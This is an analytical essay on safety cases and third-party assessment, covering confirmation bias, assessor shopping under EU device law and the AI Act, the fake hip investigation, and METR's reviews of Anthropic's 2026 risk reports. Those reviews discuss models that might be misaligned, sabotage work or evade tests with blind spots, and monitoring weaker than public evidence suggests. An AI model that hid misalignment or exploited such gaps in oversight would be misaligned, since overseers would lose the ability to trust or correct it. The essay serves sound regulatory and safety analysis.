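The Nimrod safety case missed serious hazards despite the involvement of an independent adviser. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, "compliance-only exercises", audits that looked only at process, and prior assumptions of safety. A reviewer who also assumes the aircraft is safe will tend to read a long file as confirmation. However, the inquiry examined this safety case because an aircraft had crashed, so it cannot show how often safety cases miss serious hazards.

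### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. Engineers who have to write one know the conclusion before they start, so they will naturally collect evidence that fits it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. The maker of the pedestrian detector, for example, has 990 successes to report and no reason to collect images at night.

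Leveson would rather have regulators require specific steps. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a firm following a required process is not subject to this bias, because it does not select which information to give the regulator. This is persuasive where the list of steps is good. A firm required to run a night test would have to run it whatever it believed, but if the list omitted that test, the detector could go on sale untested in the dark even if nobody was biased.

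Peter Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who check civil aircraft in the United States would not suffer from the same bias. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew of companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment both in civil aviation and under safety-case rules, and saw no difference in how assessors approached the two. These are practitioners' impressions of assessors, so they do little to answer Leveson's point about the people who write the case.

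Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, dismiss some criticisms of them as resting on false premises, such as the idea that firms only write a safety case at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research as evidence that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli and colleagues also point out that one could ask of any safety activity whether it is worth its cost. Neither advocates nor critics have much evidence on how well safety cases work compared with the alternatives.

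The usual remedy is to make the writers argue against their own safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that a safety case also examine why the system might be unsafe, and Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" for a similar reason. An engineer at the detector firm who had to find the conditions in which the detector misses most people would probably think of darkness within minutes. Whether the engineer found subtler weaknesses would depend on how hard they looked and whether the firm wanted to know about them.

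### A low risk and a weak argument

Finding holes in a safety argument does not show that the system is dangerous. The same contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* observes that some systems with arguments "full of holes" turn out to be acceptably safe in use. In recent reviews of AI developers' risk reports, some assessors accepted a conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning. These reports are not written to a product standard, so the reviewers have no clauses to check them against.

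In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, is low. One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, without Anthropic's knowledge, is "very unlikely". Each of the four claims supporting it is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger wording if they are reasonably independent. But if Anthropic's tests have a blind spot, its good experience with earlier models and its assessment of the new ones could both be wrong for the same reason. A reviewer has to judge whether the claims are independent enough, much as the assessor of a pedestrian detector has to judge whether its misses in successive images are independent.

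In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. If the next model is much more capable, METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low will no longer apply, but Anthropic could repeat its own argument almost unchanged.

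The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider could easily have found the argument more convincing than they did. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

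METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows more precisely how a conclusion can be stronger than its evidence supports. In February, Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would therefore have produced the same reassuring result if all 16 had put the chance at 40%.

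Five employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them afterwards and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges. It noted that contacting only people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results. The survey's introduction also described it as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the survey asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

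METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports resembles the Nimrod's 30 years without a fire. Unlike METR's tests, it is evidence only to the extent that someone would have noticed and reported such automation.

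METR scored the argument's rigour separately from its agreement with each claim. It found significant issues with the rigour of three of the five main claims, yet agreed with four and was uncertain about one. It marked no issue as critical, a grade it reserved for flaws that made it significantly disagree with a key conclusion. METR added that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have marked some issues as critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. The same flaw can therefore get a milder grade when the reviewer has outside evidence that the conclusion is right. An assessor of a new product, without months of public use as evidence, would have to grade it more severely.

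METR also accepted the main conclusion in its two other 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but called several supporting claims weak. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Counting only the verdicts would give four passes out of four and leave out nearly everything METR found.

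Pass rates can make careless reviewers look better than careful ones. Suppose 100 firms each submit one system, and 90 of the systems are safe. The safety arguments are visibly weak for 24 of the safe systems and 6 of the unsafe ones. One reviewer passes every system, and another rejects every system with a visibly weak argument.

| | Passes everything | Refuses weak arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
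| Safe systems passed | 90 | 66 |
| Unsafe systems passed | 10 | 4 |
| Verdicts that match the system's actual safety | 90 | 72 |

The careless reviewer is right more often, because most of the systems are safe, but approves more than twice as many dangerous ones. Rejecting weak arguments stops six dangerous systems. It also turns away 24 firms with safe systems, which can reapply after spending time and money on the missing tests.

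### Refusing a file under a vague clause

An assessor who notices that an argument is weak may also have to defend refusing it. Suppose the standard for pedestrian detectors required them to find 95% of adults at night. An assessor who doubted the daytime test could cite that clause, and the firm would have to test at night. If the clause required only "sufficient data", the assessor would first have to show that daytime images are insufficient, and the firm could answer that its own reading is just as defensible. Passing the file may then be easier to justify than refusing it, even without commercial pressure.

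This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. One engineer, a contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes something close to it in a single clause of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Firms that want to reuse old software in a new product can argue that it is "proven in use", and the engineer considers the requirements for this weak because they amount to "adequate documentation". The engineer sees no systematic bias in assessors but thinks rules like this one induce bias.

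*Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* deals with standards that set goals and let the firm choose the method. Under these standards, an assessor's confidence also depends on factors such as how novel the argument is and how experienced the people behind it are, which often go unstated during certification. An assessor who distrusts a file for such a reason may be right but will find it hard to put the reason in a refusal letter.

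Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, sees a similar difficulty with AI developers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that the industry lacks shared standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. The same openness would let other experts judge whether an assessor's doubts about a disputed product file were reasonable, but it would be hard to arrange because notified bodies normally keep their reasoning confidential.

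METR's reviews are some evidence against the mechanism, because its staff criticised Anthropic's arguments at length without having a clause to cite. But they did not have to refuse anything, and Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months by the time METR finished reviewing the February report. A notified body that writes an equally critical assessment must also decide whether the product can be sold.

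A vague clause can also help a sceptical assessor. If the standard required a 95% detection rate in daylight and did not cover night-time, the firm could point to its 99% and demand a certificate. A clause requiring "sufficient data" gives the assessor grounds to ask about performance at night. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could give the same flawed file to two groups of assessors, one using a numerical clause and the other an open one, and count how many in each group notice the flaw and how many then refuse the file.

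## Does the choice of assessor let weak cases through?

When a notified body refuses a weak file, the manufacturer can gather better evidence, give up, or look for another body that will accept the file as it stands. Critics call this last option "forum shopping". A committee of British MPs was shocked to hear of it in 2012, according to the UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants*. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers reported the committee's finding that some manufacturers turned down by one notified body then got another to approve the same implant.

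### What a firm gains by choosing

Suppose each assessor has a 10% chance of passing a weak file. A firm that can try up to five assessors in turn fails only if all five refuse, so its chance of a certificate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Assessors may also differ in strictness. Suppose nine out of ten pass the weak file 2% of the time and the tenth passes it 50% of the time. The average pass rate is then 6.8%, but most firms that choose carefully will pick the tenth assessor and have a 50% chance of passing.

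| How the firm chooses among the ten | Chance that the weak file passes |
| --- | --- |
| One assessor at random | 6.8% |
| Up to five assessors in turn, in random order | 32% |
| The lenient assessor, at the first attempt | 50% |

Here, knowing which assessor to choose helps firms with weak files more than persistence does. If 100 such firms chose an assessor at random, about seven would get certificates, compared with about 50 if they all knew which assessor was lenient.

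The arithmetic treats the verdicts as independent, so it overstates the value of further attempts if the assessors tend to miss the same flaws. It also assumes that the firm sends the same file each time and that nobody tells the next assessor about the last refusal. The 50% assessor is invented, but lasting differences in strictness are realistic, as the six legal experts' scores suggested.

Applying to one assessor after another is slow. Most medical device certificates have taken 13 to 24 months, so five full assessments could take more than five years. A firm therefore has good reason to look for a lenient assessor before it applies, by asking for quotations and noting what each assessor wants to see.

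Second applications can also correct wrongful refusals. Suppose each assessor wrongly refuses a sound file 10% of the time. If firms may try one more assessor, the share of sound files that never get a certificate falls from 10% to 1%. But in the simpler example, where every assessor passes the weak file 10% of the time, that file's chance of a certificate rises from 10% to 19%. Banning second applications would therefore block some good products as well as some weak ones.

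### The rules against shopping

EU device law lets a manufacturer apply again to a different assessor, but its rules are meant to ensure that the new assessor knows about the earlier application. Under Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer may choose any notified body designated for its type of device, but may not apply to two at once for the same assessment. It must tell a new body about any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision. A notified body must also inform the others when a manufacturer withdraws. Without that duty, a firm that expected a refusal could withdraw and apply elsewhere with no refusal on its record.

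The AI Act has similar rules. Annex VII requires the provider to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell one another which certificates and quality system approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, but it does not mention applications that the provider withdraws. The declaration might cover those, although a provider that changed a few pages could argue that its new file is not "the same application". AI medical devices go through the device law procedure, so that law's stricter rule on withdrawn applications should apply to them.

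These rules do not cover conversations before an application, so a manufacturer may ask ten bodies for a price and compare their questions without applying to any of them. The British committee's suggestion would have gone further. It wanted notified bodies to consider publishing details of every approach by a manufacturer, whether completed or not. A refusal also does not bind the next body. If the clause requires "sufficient" clinical data, the new assessor can read the earlier refusal and disagree with it in good faith.

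For most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own system, so it does not choose an outside assessor.

### The fictitious hip implant

In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tried shopping for an assessor. They posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer with a metal-on-metal artificial hip called the Changi TMH, which they had modelled on a hip that its real manufacturer had recalled in 2010. Their dossier disclosed that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, according to the journal's press release, carried by Medical Xpress as *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The correct decision was therefore known in advance, which is rare in studies of assessors.

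The reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies that existed at the time. Headlines about the test tended not to distinguish between a quotation, a favourable first opinion and a certificate. A quotation is only a price for doing the assessment. A favourable opinion on the design means an assessor has read the file and raised no decisive objection so far, but only a certificate would have let the firm sell the hip.

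| Stage | Notified bodies that reached it |
| --- | --- |
| Heard from the reporters | 14, in five countries |
| Received the full dossier | 1 |
| Gave a favourable opinion on the design | 1 or 2, depending on the account |
| Inspected a factory | None |
| Issued a certificate | None |

The accounts differ on how many bodies gave favourable opinions. In *Undercover action*, Godlee (2012), the *BMJ*'s editor, describes one body that received the dossier, was happy with the design, and confirmed that it would approve the hip subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* summarises the newspaper's version, in which a Slovak body and then a Czech one gave provisional approval. Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012) also describes bodies in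 both countries as "prepared to approve" the hip. The Czech body may have given its view without a full application, which would reconcile the accounts.

Only four of the 14 assessors raised concerns about the implant, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a news site about device safety. The other ten did not necessarily approve of it, since a sales department can quote a price before any engineer reads the file. Their silence is still discouraging, because this type of hip implant was already notorious.

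The reporters' conversations in those meetings bear more directly on shopping than the provisional approvals do. Notified bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates, with quotes from €2,750 to €50,000. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. One in Hungary said its clients rarely if ever failed, and an official of the Czech body ITC said it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting in Seoul where ITC's Korean partners gave a sales pitch that in effect guaranteed the hip access to the European market. When an assessor's agents make pitches like this, a manufacturer can find a lenient assessor without inside knowledge.

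Several of the organisations disputed the story. ITC said it had obeyed the law. A spokesman for SGS, a testing company whose Budapest office the reporters had visited, said its technical review would have caught the hip's problems and denied it a CE mark, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. Hungary's health authority investigated and found that the country's notified bodies had known about the device's risks and, because they had too little data about it, had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*. The authority had some interest in clearing bodies in its own country, but its finding that they issued no certificate matches the *BMJ*'s own account.

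The test cannot show how common such lenience was, although a firm with a weak product needs only one willing body. The reporters chose which bodies to approach, and only one is known to have assessed the whole dossier. Even if just one body in 20 had been ready to approve the hip, reporters who tried 14 would have had about an even chance of finding one (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%). They also had no sound dossier to send out for comparison, so nobody knows whether the same assessors would have been stricter or more lenient with a good hip.

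Loose wording helped let weak cases through. In evidence to British MPs, the BMJ (2012) said that the directives of the time let notified bodies decide how much clinical data to require, and what kind, even for the riskiest devices. A body that asked for no clinical study could therefore win the client and still defend its reading of the law. A rule requiring a trial of a certain size for every new hip implant would have removed that selling point.

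### Later cases

Journalists also carried out the closest thing to a repeat, two years later. Reporters from *Radar*, a Dutch television programme, cut up the net from a bag of mandarins, photographed it and presented it as a vaginal mesh, an implant for women with a prolapse. One of them recalls in *Meet the Investigators*, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, that an assessor saw no problem with selling the product.

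*Radar* visited four notified bodies, and one of them, TÜV Austria, gives a very different account of what happened. In its *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar', 1-12 & 8-12-2014* (2014), TÜV Austria says that it gave the reporters a list of 14 objections during the meeting they secretly filmed, and that the broadcast never mentioned them. It says the file had no risk management documents and no proof that the mesh met the essential requirements, and that it had asked several times for a sample without getting one. The full assessment, which it had estimated would take at least 80 hours, never began.

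That reply shows that TÜV Austria noticed missing documents, which a better-prepared fraud would have included. It is unclear whether TÜV Austria would have noticed the fruit net, because its medical experts had not yet looked at the file and most of the 14 objections were about form.

The programme also emphasised a remark by TÜV Austria's expert that only one file in 250 had failed. The company explained that manufacturers normally correct the faults it finds, and that the one failure was a firm that no longer wanted to finish the process. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of lenience by itself, because the rate would be low whether the corrections were thorough or the assessor eventually stopped asking for them.

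Sometimes a manufacturer turned down by one assessor succeeds with another because it has gathered more evidence. Nanostim, a pacemaker without leads, failed to get a CE mark from a German body, which was concerned that it had been tested only in sheep. The Guardian's *Faulty pacemaker raises concerns over medical device testing* (2018) reports that the British body BSI approved it a year later. By then the manufacturer had a three-month trial of 33 patients, one of whom had died when the implantation perforated the heart. The two bodies assessed different evidence, so their decisions do not show that one was more lenient.

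They don't show that BSI was right either. By October 2016, the manufacturer had received 34 reports of batteries failing early among 1,423 patients, or 2.4%. A three-month trial could hardly have revealed that a battery meant to last ten years would fail after two or three. An assessor who accepted the trial had to rely on other evidence of how long the battery would last, and a stricter assessor might have asked for more of that evidence.

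Both undercover tests took place under the old directives. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, or under the AI Act.

### Fraud is a different problem

A stricter reading of the file would not have exposed the PIP breast implants, which are often mentioned alongside the fake hip. The French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, told its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, that it used an approved medical gel. It then filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid the evidence when auditors came. A French court convicted its founder of fraud in 2013. Differing interpretations of "appropriate" and "sufficient" had little to do with the case, because no reading of the law allowed the firm to lie about the filling.

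An unannounced visit or a test of implants from the warehouse might have caught PIP. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old directive to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. They had to act only when they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Medical Device Regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

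Competition between notified bodies could still have played a part in cases like this, because a body that makes few visits can charge less. But inspection is the remedy for a false file, while stopping an honest file with a weak argument requires an assessor willing to refuse it.

### What happens when the client no longer chooses

The best field evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state regulator, that covered 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Each plant had to submit a yearly audit of its air and water pollution. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new audit system.

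| | Usual system | Trial system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |

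Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. In 29% of cases the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Some auditors had probably not measured anything, since the usual fee was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples.

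The trial system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then cut their actual emissions into air and water too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). The dirtiest plants improved most.

The same auditors reported more truthfully when the plant could not dismiss them, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each.

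The researchers changed four things together, so we don't know how much of this was due to taking away the plant's choice. They think the changes depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating the readings would achieve less if a reputation for leniency still brought auditors business.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Notified bodies spend far longer on a file than the three days a year that auditors spent at each plant, and many have more to lose. But Gujarat's auditors favoured their clients even though they were checking readings against numerical limits, with no words like "appropriate" to interpret, so precise wording does not remove the incentive to be lenient. The numerical limits did make the lenience easy to prove, because an engineer could repeat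 the measurement and get a different number. If a second notified body rereads a file under a clause that requires "sufficient data" and disagrees, its opinion does not prove that the first was lenient.

Studies of other private assessors have similar findings, though none assigned the assessors at random. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when they had audited the same factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. Some of these differences may come from the factories rather than the auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly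 had more business at stake.

### Reputation, liability and supervision

Notified bodies also have reasons to be strict. After a scandal they can lose clients and their designation, and injured patients may sue them. Defenders of the present system can add that the hip test predates nearly all of the current safeguards.

But a reputation for lenience can also attract business, because manufacturers choose their notified body and those with weak files value lenience. Manufacturers with strong files may prefer a respected body, which could leave the lenient one with the worst files. Hospitals could counter this by favouring devices certified by strict bodies, since each body's number appears beside the CE mark, but they can rarely tell which bodies are strict.

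The vagueness that lets assessors be lenient also limits their liability. In the PIP case, the Court of Justice held that national law determines when patients can claim damages from a notified body. A patient who sues a body for approving a weak file would generally have to show that it did something wrong, and the body can answer that its reading of "sufficient" was defensible.

Supervision has changed most since 2012. Scrutiny after the hip test reduced the number of notified bodies under the old directive from 75 to 58 over several years, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, and only 11 had qualified under the new regulation by February 2020. The number has since recovered, and joint teams now help to assess applicants. If these reforms removed mainly the most lenient bodies, they may have helped far more than the average suggests. In the example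 of ten assessors, closing the lenient one lowers a weak file's average chance of passing from 6.8% to 2%, but for a firm that knew which assessor was lenient, the chance falls from 50% to 2%.

Gujarat is a reason not to assume that the stricter rules worked. Its auditors also worked under strict rules. The regulator recertified them every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. Nearly three in ten audits were still false, because hardly anyone checked the readings. Joint assessment teams check notified bodies more closely than that, but nobody has published a test under the new regulation that sent a file with a known flaw to several bodies and counted how many certified it.

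Under the AI Act, private assessors answer to public authorities. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that EU product law relies on a single accreditation body in each country, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors the private assessors. An assessor looking for a lenient supervisor therefore has less choice than a manufacturer looking for a lenient assessor.

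Providers of biometric systems will also have little choice of assessor at first, because accreditation for that work began only recently. A firm that gets a refusal may have nowhere else to go, and an assessor with a long queue loses little by turning a client away. This will change as more assessors enter the market.

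## What makes assessments more consistent, and what does that cost?

Suppose every assessor of emergency-call software had to apply the same test, which requires the software to catch 90% of the critical calls in a fixed set of recordings. Assessors would hardly ever disagree, but they would all pass software that did well on those recordings and badly on real calls. A remedy can make assessors agree without improving their verdicts, while other remedies can improve the verdicts without reducing disagreement.

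### Common specifications

The most direct way to reduce interpretive latitude is to replace guidance with detailed, binding rules. The Commission did this in 2026 for the procedures that medical device assessors follow. For the AI Act's requirements, it could adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it writes itself.

The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out the conditions. The Commission must first have asked the standards organisations for a standard. They must then have refused, missed the deadline, dealt inadequately with fundamental rights or delivered a standard that does not match the request. The Commission also cannot have already cited a standard covering the same requirements, or expect to cite one within a "reasonable period".

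CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline. The only standard the Commission has cited covers quality management, so it does not block a specification on accuracy or data. It is still unclear what counts as a reasonable period. Under a recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should consider whether a delay is due to the standard's technical complexity.

Common specifications would leave providers less room than harmonised standards do. A provider that departs from a common specification must justify that its own solution meets the Act's requirements to a level "at least equivalent" to the specification. If a specification required call software to catch 85% of critical calls on noisy lines, a provider that used a different test would struggle to show equivalence without also measuring that percentage.

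Nobody can yet say how much common specifications would narrow differences between assessors, because the Commission has adopted none under the Act. The carmakers' workshop suggests that written rules help only if they cover the facts that assessors would otherwise assume. Validity depends on whether the Commission chooses a good measure and a good threshold.

### Sector standards and shared tests

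Standards for a single field can be more precise than general ones, and the 2026 amendments should produce some. They require the Commission to request, "without undue delay", documents that help firms comply with the AI Act and a product law together. This could give medical software its own tests. The duty does not cover hiring, credit and emergency-call software, because they have no such product law.

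Tamponi and colleagues would add a shared repository that links each test to the risks it addresses and records its limitations. For emergency-call software, it might list line noise, regional accents, whispering and crying, with a recommended test for each. Two assessors who used the list would ask for the same four results, and a provider could not test only the disturbance its software handles best. This could improve validity as well as agreement if the list reflected how such software fails in practice. Assessors could still disagree about which scores to accept.

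The repository is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it makes assessors agree more. It would also need constant upkeep. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months and that a similar OECD catalogue is out of date. New methods from providers would remain informative, or non-binding, until the standards organisations adopted them, so an assessor could suggest a new test but could not use the repository to require it.

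### Coordination between notified bodies

Under the AI Act, the Commission must set up a group in which notified bodies for high-risk AI coordinate their work. National authorities must ensure that the bodies they designate take part, directly or through representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 38* page. The article's text does not give the group power to settle disagreements. The authorities have their own forum, a standing sub-group of the AI Board described in the AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*.

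Notified bodies can settle on a common practice without a rule that requires it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on conformity assessment, gives an example from medical software. The old directives let manufacturers choose procedures based on examining a sample product or checking production. Notified bodies still expected software makers to have their whole quality system assessed as well, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The current regulation does not require this either, but CEN-CENELEC knows of no software manufacturer that has chosen another route.

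In that case, the bodies agreed on a demanding practice and manufacturers accepted it. CEN-CENELEC does not show that the software became safer as a result, and a group could equally agree on a lenient practice. Its members compete for clients, so a strict position is hard to keep if one of them adopts a more lenient one. The group also has no influence over providers that assess themselves.

### Competence rules for auditors

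ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for companies that audit and certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's report places it in a chain where one standard applies to the firm, others to the auditor who checks the firm, and another to the accreditation body that checks the auditor.

Better training could improve validity. In the study of factory audits, less-trained teams reported fewer violations, which may mean they missed some. But shared training does not guarantee agreement. The six legal experts who scored AI Act files had attended the same training session and still agreed only moderately. No published study compares AI auditors before and after they adopted ISO/IEC 42006.

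ISO/IEC 42006 is also limited to auditors who judge how a firm organises its work. An auditor can be fully competent under it without having to decide whether call software that misses one in five critical calls is good enough. For outside assessment of high-risk AI systems, the technical report favours ISO/IEC 17065, a general standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services.

### A blind test with planted defects

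Laboratories check one another through proficiency testing. An organiser sends each laboratory a portion of the same sample and compares the results with a reference value. Suppose the reference value for lead in a water sample is 10 micrograms per litre and the organiser allows a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory that reports 13.5 is 3.5 standard deviations above the reference value and would normally have to find the cause. CEN-CENELEC's report lists the organisers of such tests among the bodies that can be accredited, so laboratories already have institutions to run them.

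A safety dossier has no reference value, but an organiser can create one by planting a defect in the dossier. For example, six assessors could each judge the same ten dossiers for fictional emergency-call products. Seven dossiers are sound, and the other three each contain one serious defect.

- *Reused recordings.* The firm tested the software on calls that it had also used for training.
- *Wrong callers.* The firm claims that the software works nationwide, but all the test calls came from one city.
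- *Buried result.* The summary reports that the software catches 90% of critical calls, while an annex shows 55% for callers who whisper.

Before the test, separate experts confirm that each defect justifies refusal and check the other seven dossiers for accidental defects. The assessors work alone, receive the dossiers in different orders and do not know how many are defective. They give written reasons for their verdicts.

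The table shows two invented outcomes. In panel A, all six assessors refuse the dossier with reused recordings and pass everything else. In panel B, four of the six refuse each defective dossier, and two of the sound dossiers get one refusal each.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of verdicts on the same dossier that match | 100% | 77% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 | 0.38 |
| Verdicts that pass a defective dossier | 12 of 18 (67%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
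| Verdicts that refuse a sound dossier | 0 of 42 | 2 of 42 (5%) |

Panel A is perfect on the first two rows, which measure inconsistency, but does twice as badly on the third, which shows whether weak arguments pass. If a regulator published only alpha, panel A would wrongly appear to be the better panel.

A refusal should count as catching the defect only if the assessor's written reasons name it. An assessor who describes the defect there but passes the dossier anyway may need firmer grounds for refusal, while one who never noticed it needs better training or more time.

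Three defective dossiers are too few to rank individual assessors. If the six assessors were equally good, each with a 50% chance of catching any defect, there would be a 55% chance (1 − 0.875⁶) that at least one caught all three, and the same chance that at least one missed all three. A regulator would need to test assessors on many more defective dossiers before it could fairly penalise any of them.

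The test would also be expensive. Sixty assessments would cost €450,000 at €7,500 each, the upper estimate that Marino and colleagues cite for the AI Act, and the organiser would still have to pay for writing the dossiers. Assessors who know they are being tested will probably take more care, but a covert test would need special legal permission, because an organiser that posed as a provider and applied to six notified bodies would break the rule against lodging the same application twice.

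A blind test only measures differences. To narrow them, the organiser would have to show assessors what they missed and test them again with new dossiers.

### A second assessor

A second assessment protects against one assessor's oversights, provided the second assessor has not seen the first verdict. The two researchers who read the same published safety cases found mostly different flaws, so a second assessor can make an assessment more valid without making assessors more consistent.

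Someone must decide the outcome when the two assessors disagree. Suppose each assessor passes a weak file half the time and refuses a sound one 10% of the time.

| Rule | Weak file passes | Sound file refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One assessor | 50% | 10% |
| Two assessors, and either can block the product | 25% | 19% |
| Two assessors, and both must refuse to block it | 75% | 1% |

Compared with using one assessor, letting either of two assessors block a product halves the number of weak files that pass but nearly doubles wrongful refusals. Blocking the product only when both assessors object makes weak files more likely to pass. These figures assume that the two assessors err independently.

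A regulator could limit the cost by reassessing a random fifth of files, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. At €7,500 per assessment, that would add an average of €1,500 per file. Assessors would not know in advance which files a colleague would reassess, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

### Publishing the reasons

When a notified body refuses a certificate under the AI Act, it must give the applicant detailed reasons. Outsiders would learn much more if every body also published a short summary of why it accepted a product. For the call software, the body might write that the software caught 80% of critical calls on clear lines and 65% on noisy ones, and that it accepted this because staff answer every call immediately. If another body accepted 50% for a similar product, outsiders could then ask it to justify the difference.

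Over time, such summaries could work like court precedents and draw assessors towards a common reading. They would improve validity only if someone spotted mistakes and the body took notice. Researchers could spot some of these mistakes, as could emergency services choosing between products.

However, a firm with a weak file could use the summaries to find the most lenient notified body. Notified bodies might also write bland summaries to protect trade secrets or avoid criticism. Experience with medical devices is discouraging because manufacturers have left most of their clinical investigation reports unpublished.

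### When firms optimise for the metric

When a requirement is precise, firms know what to measure and also what to optimise for. This can lead to what Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues call specification overfitting, where developers improve a system on a specified metric at the expense of its main task or other requirements (*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

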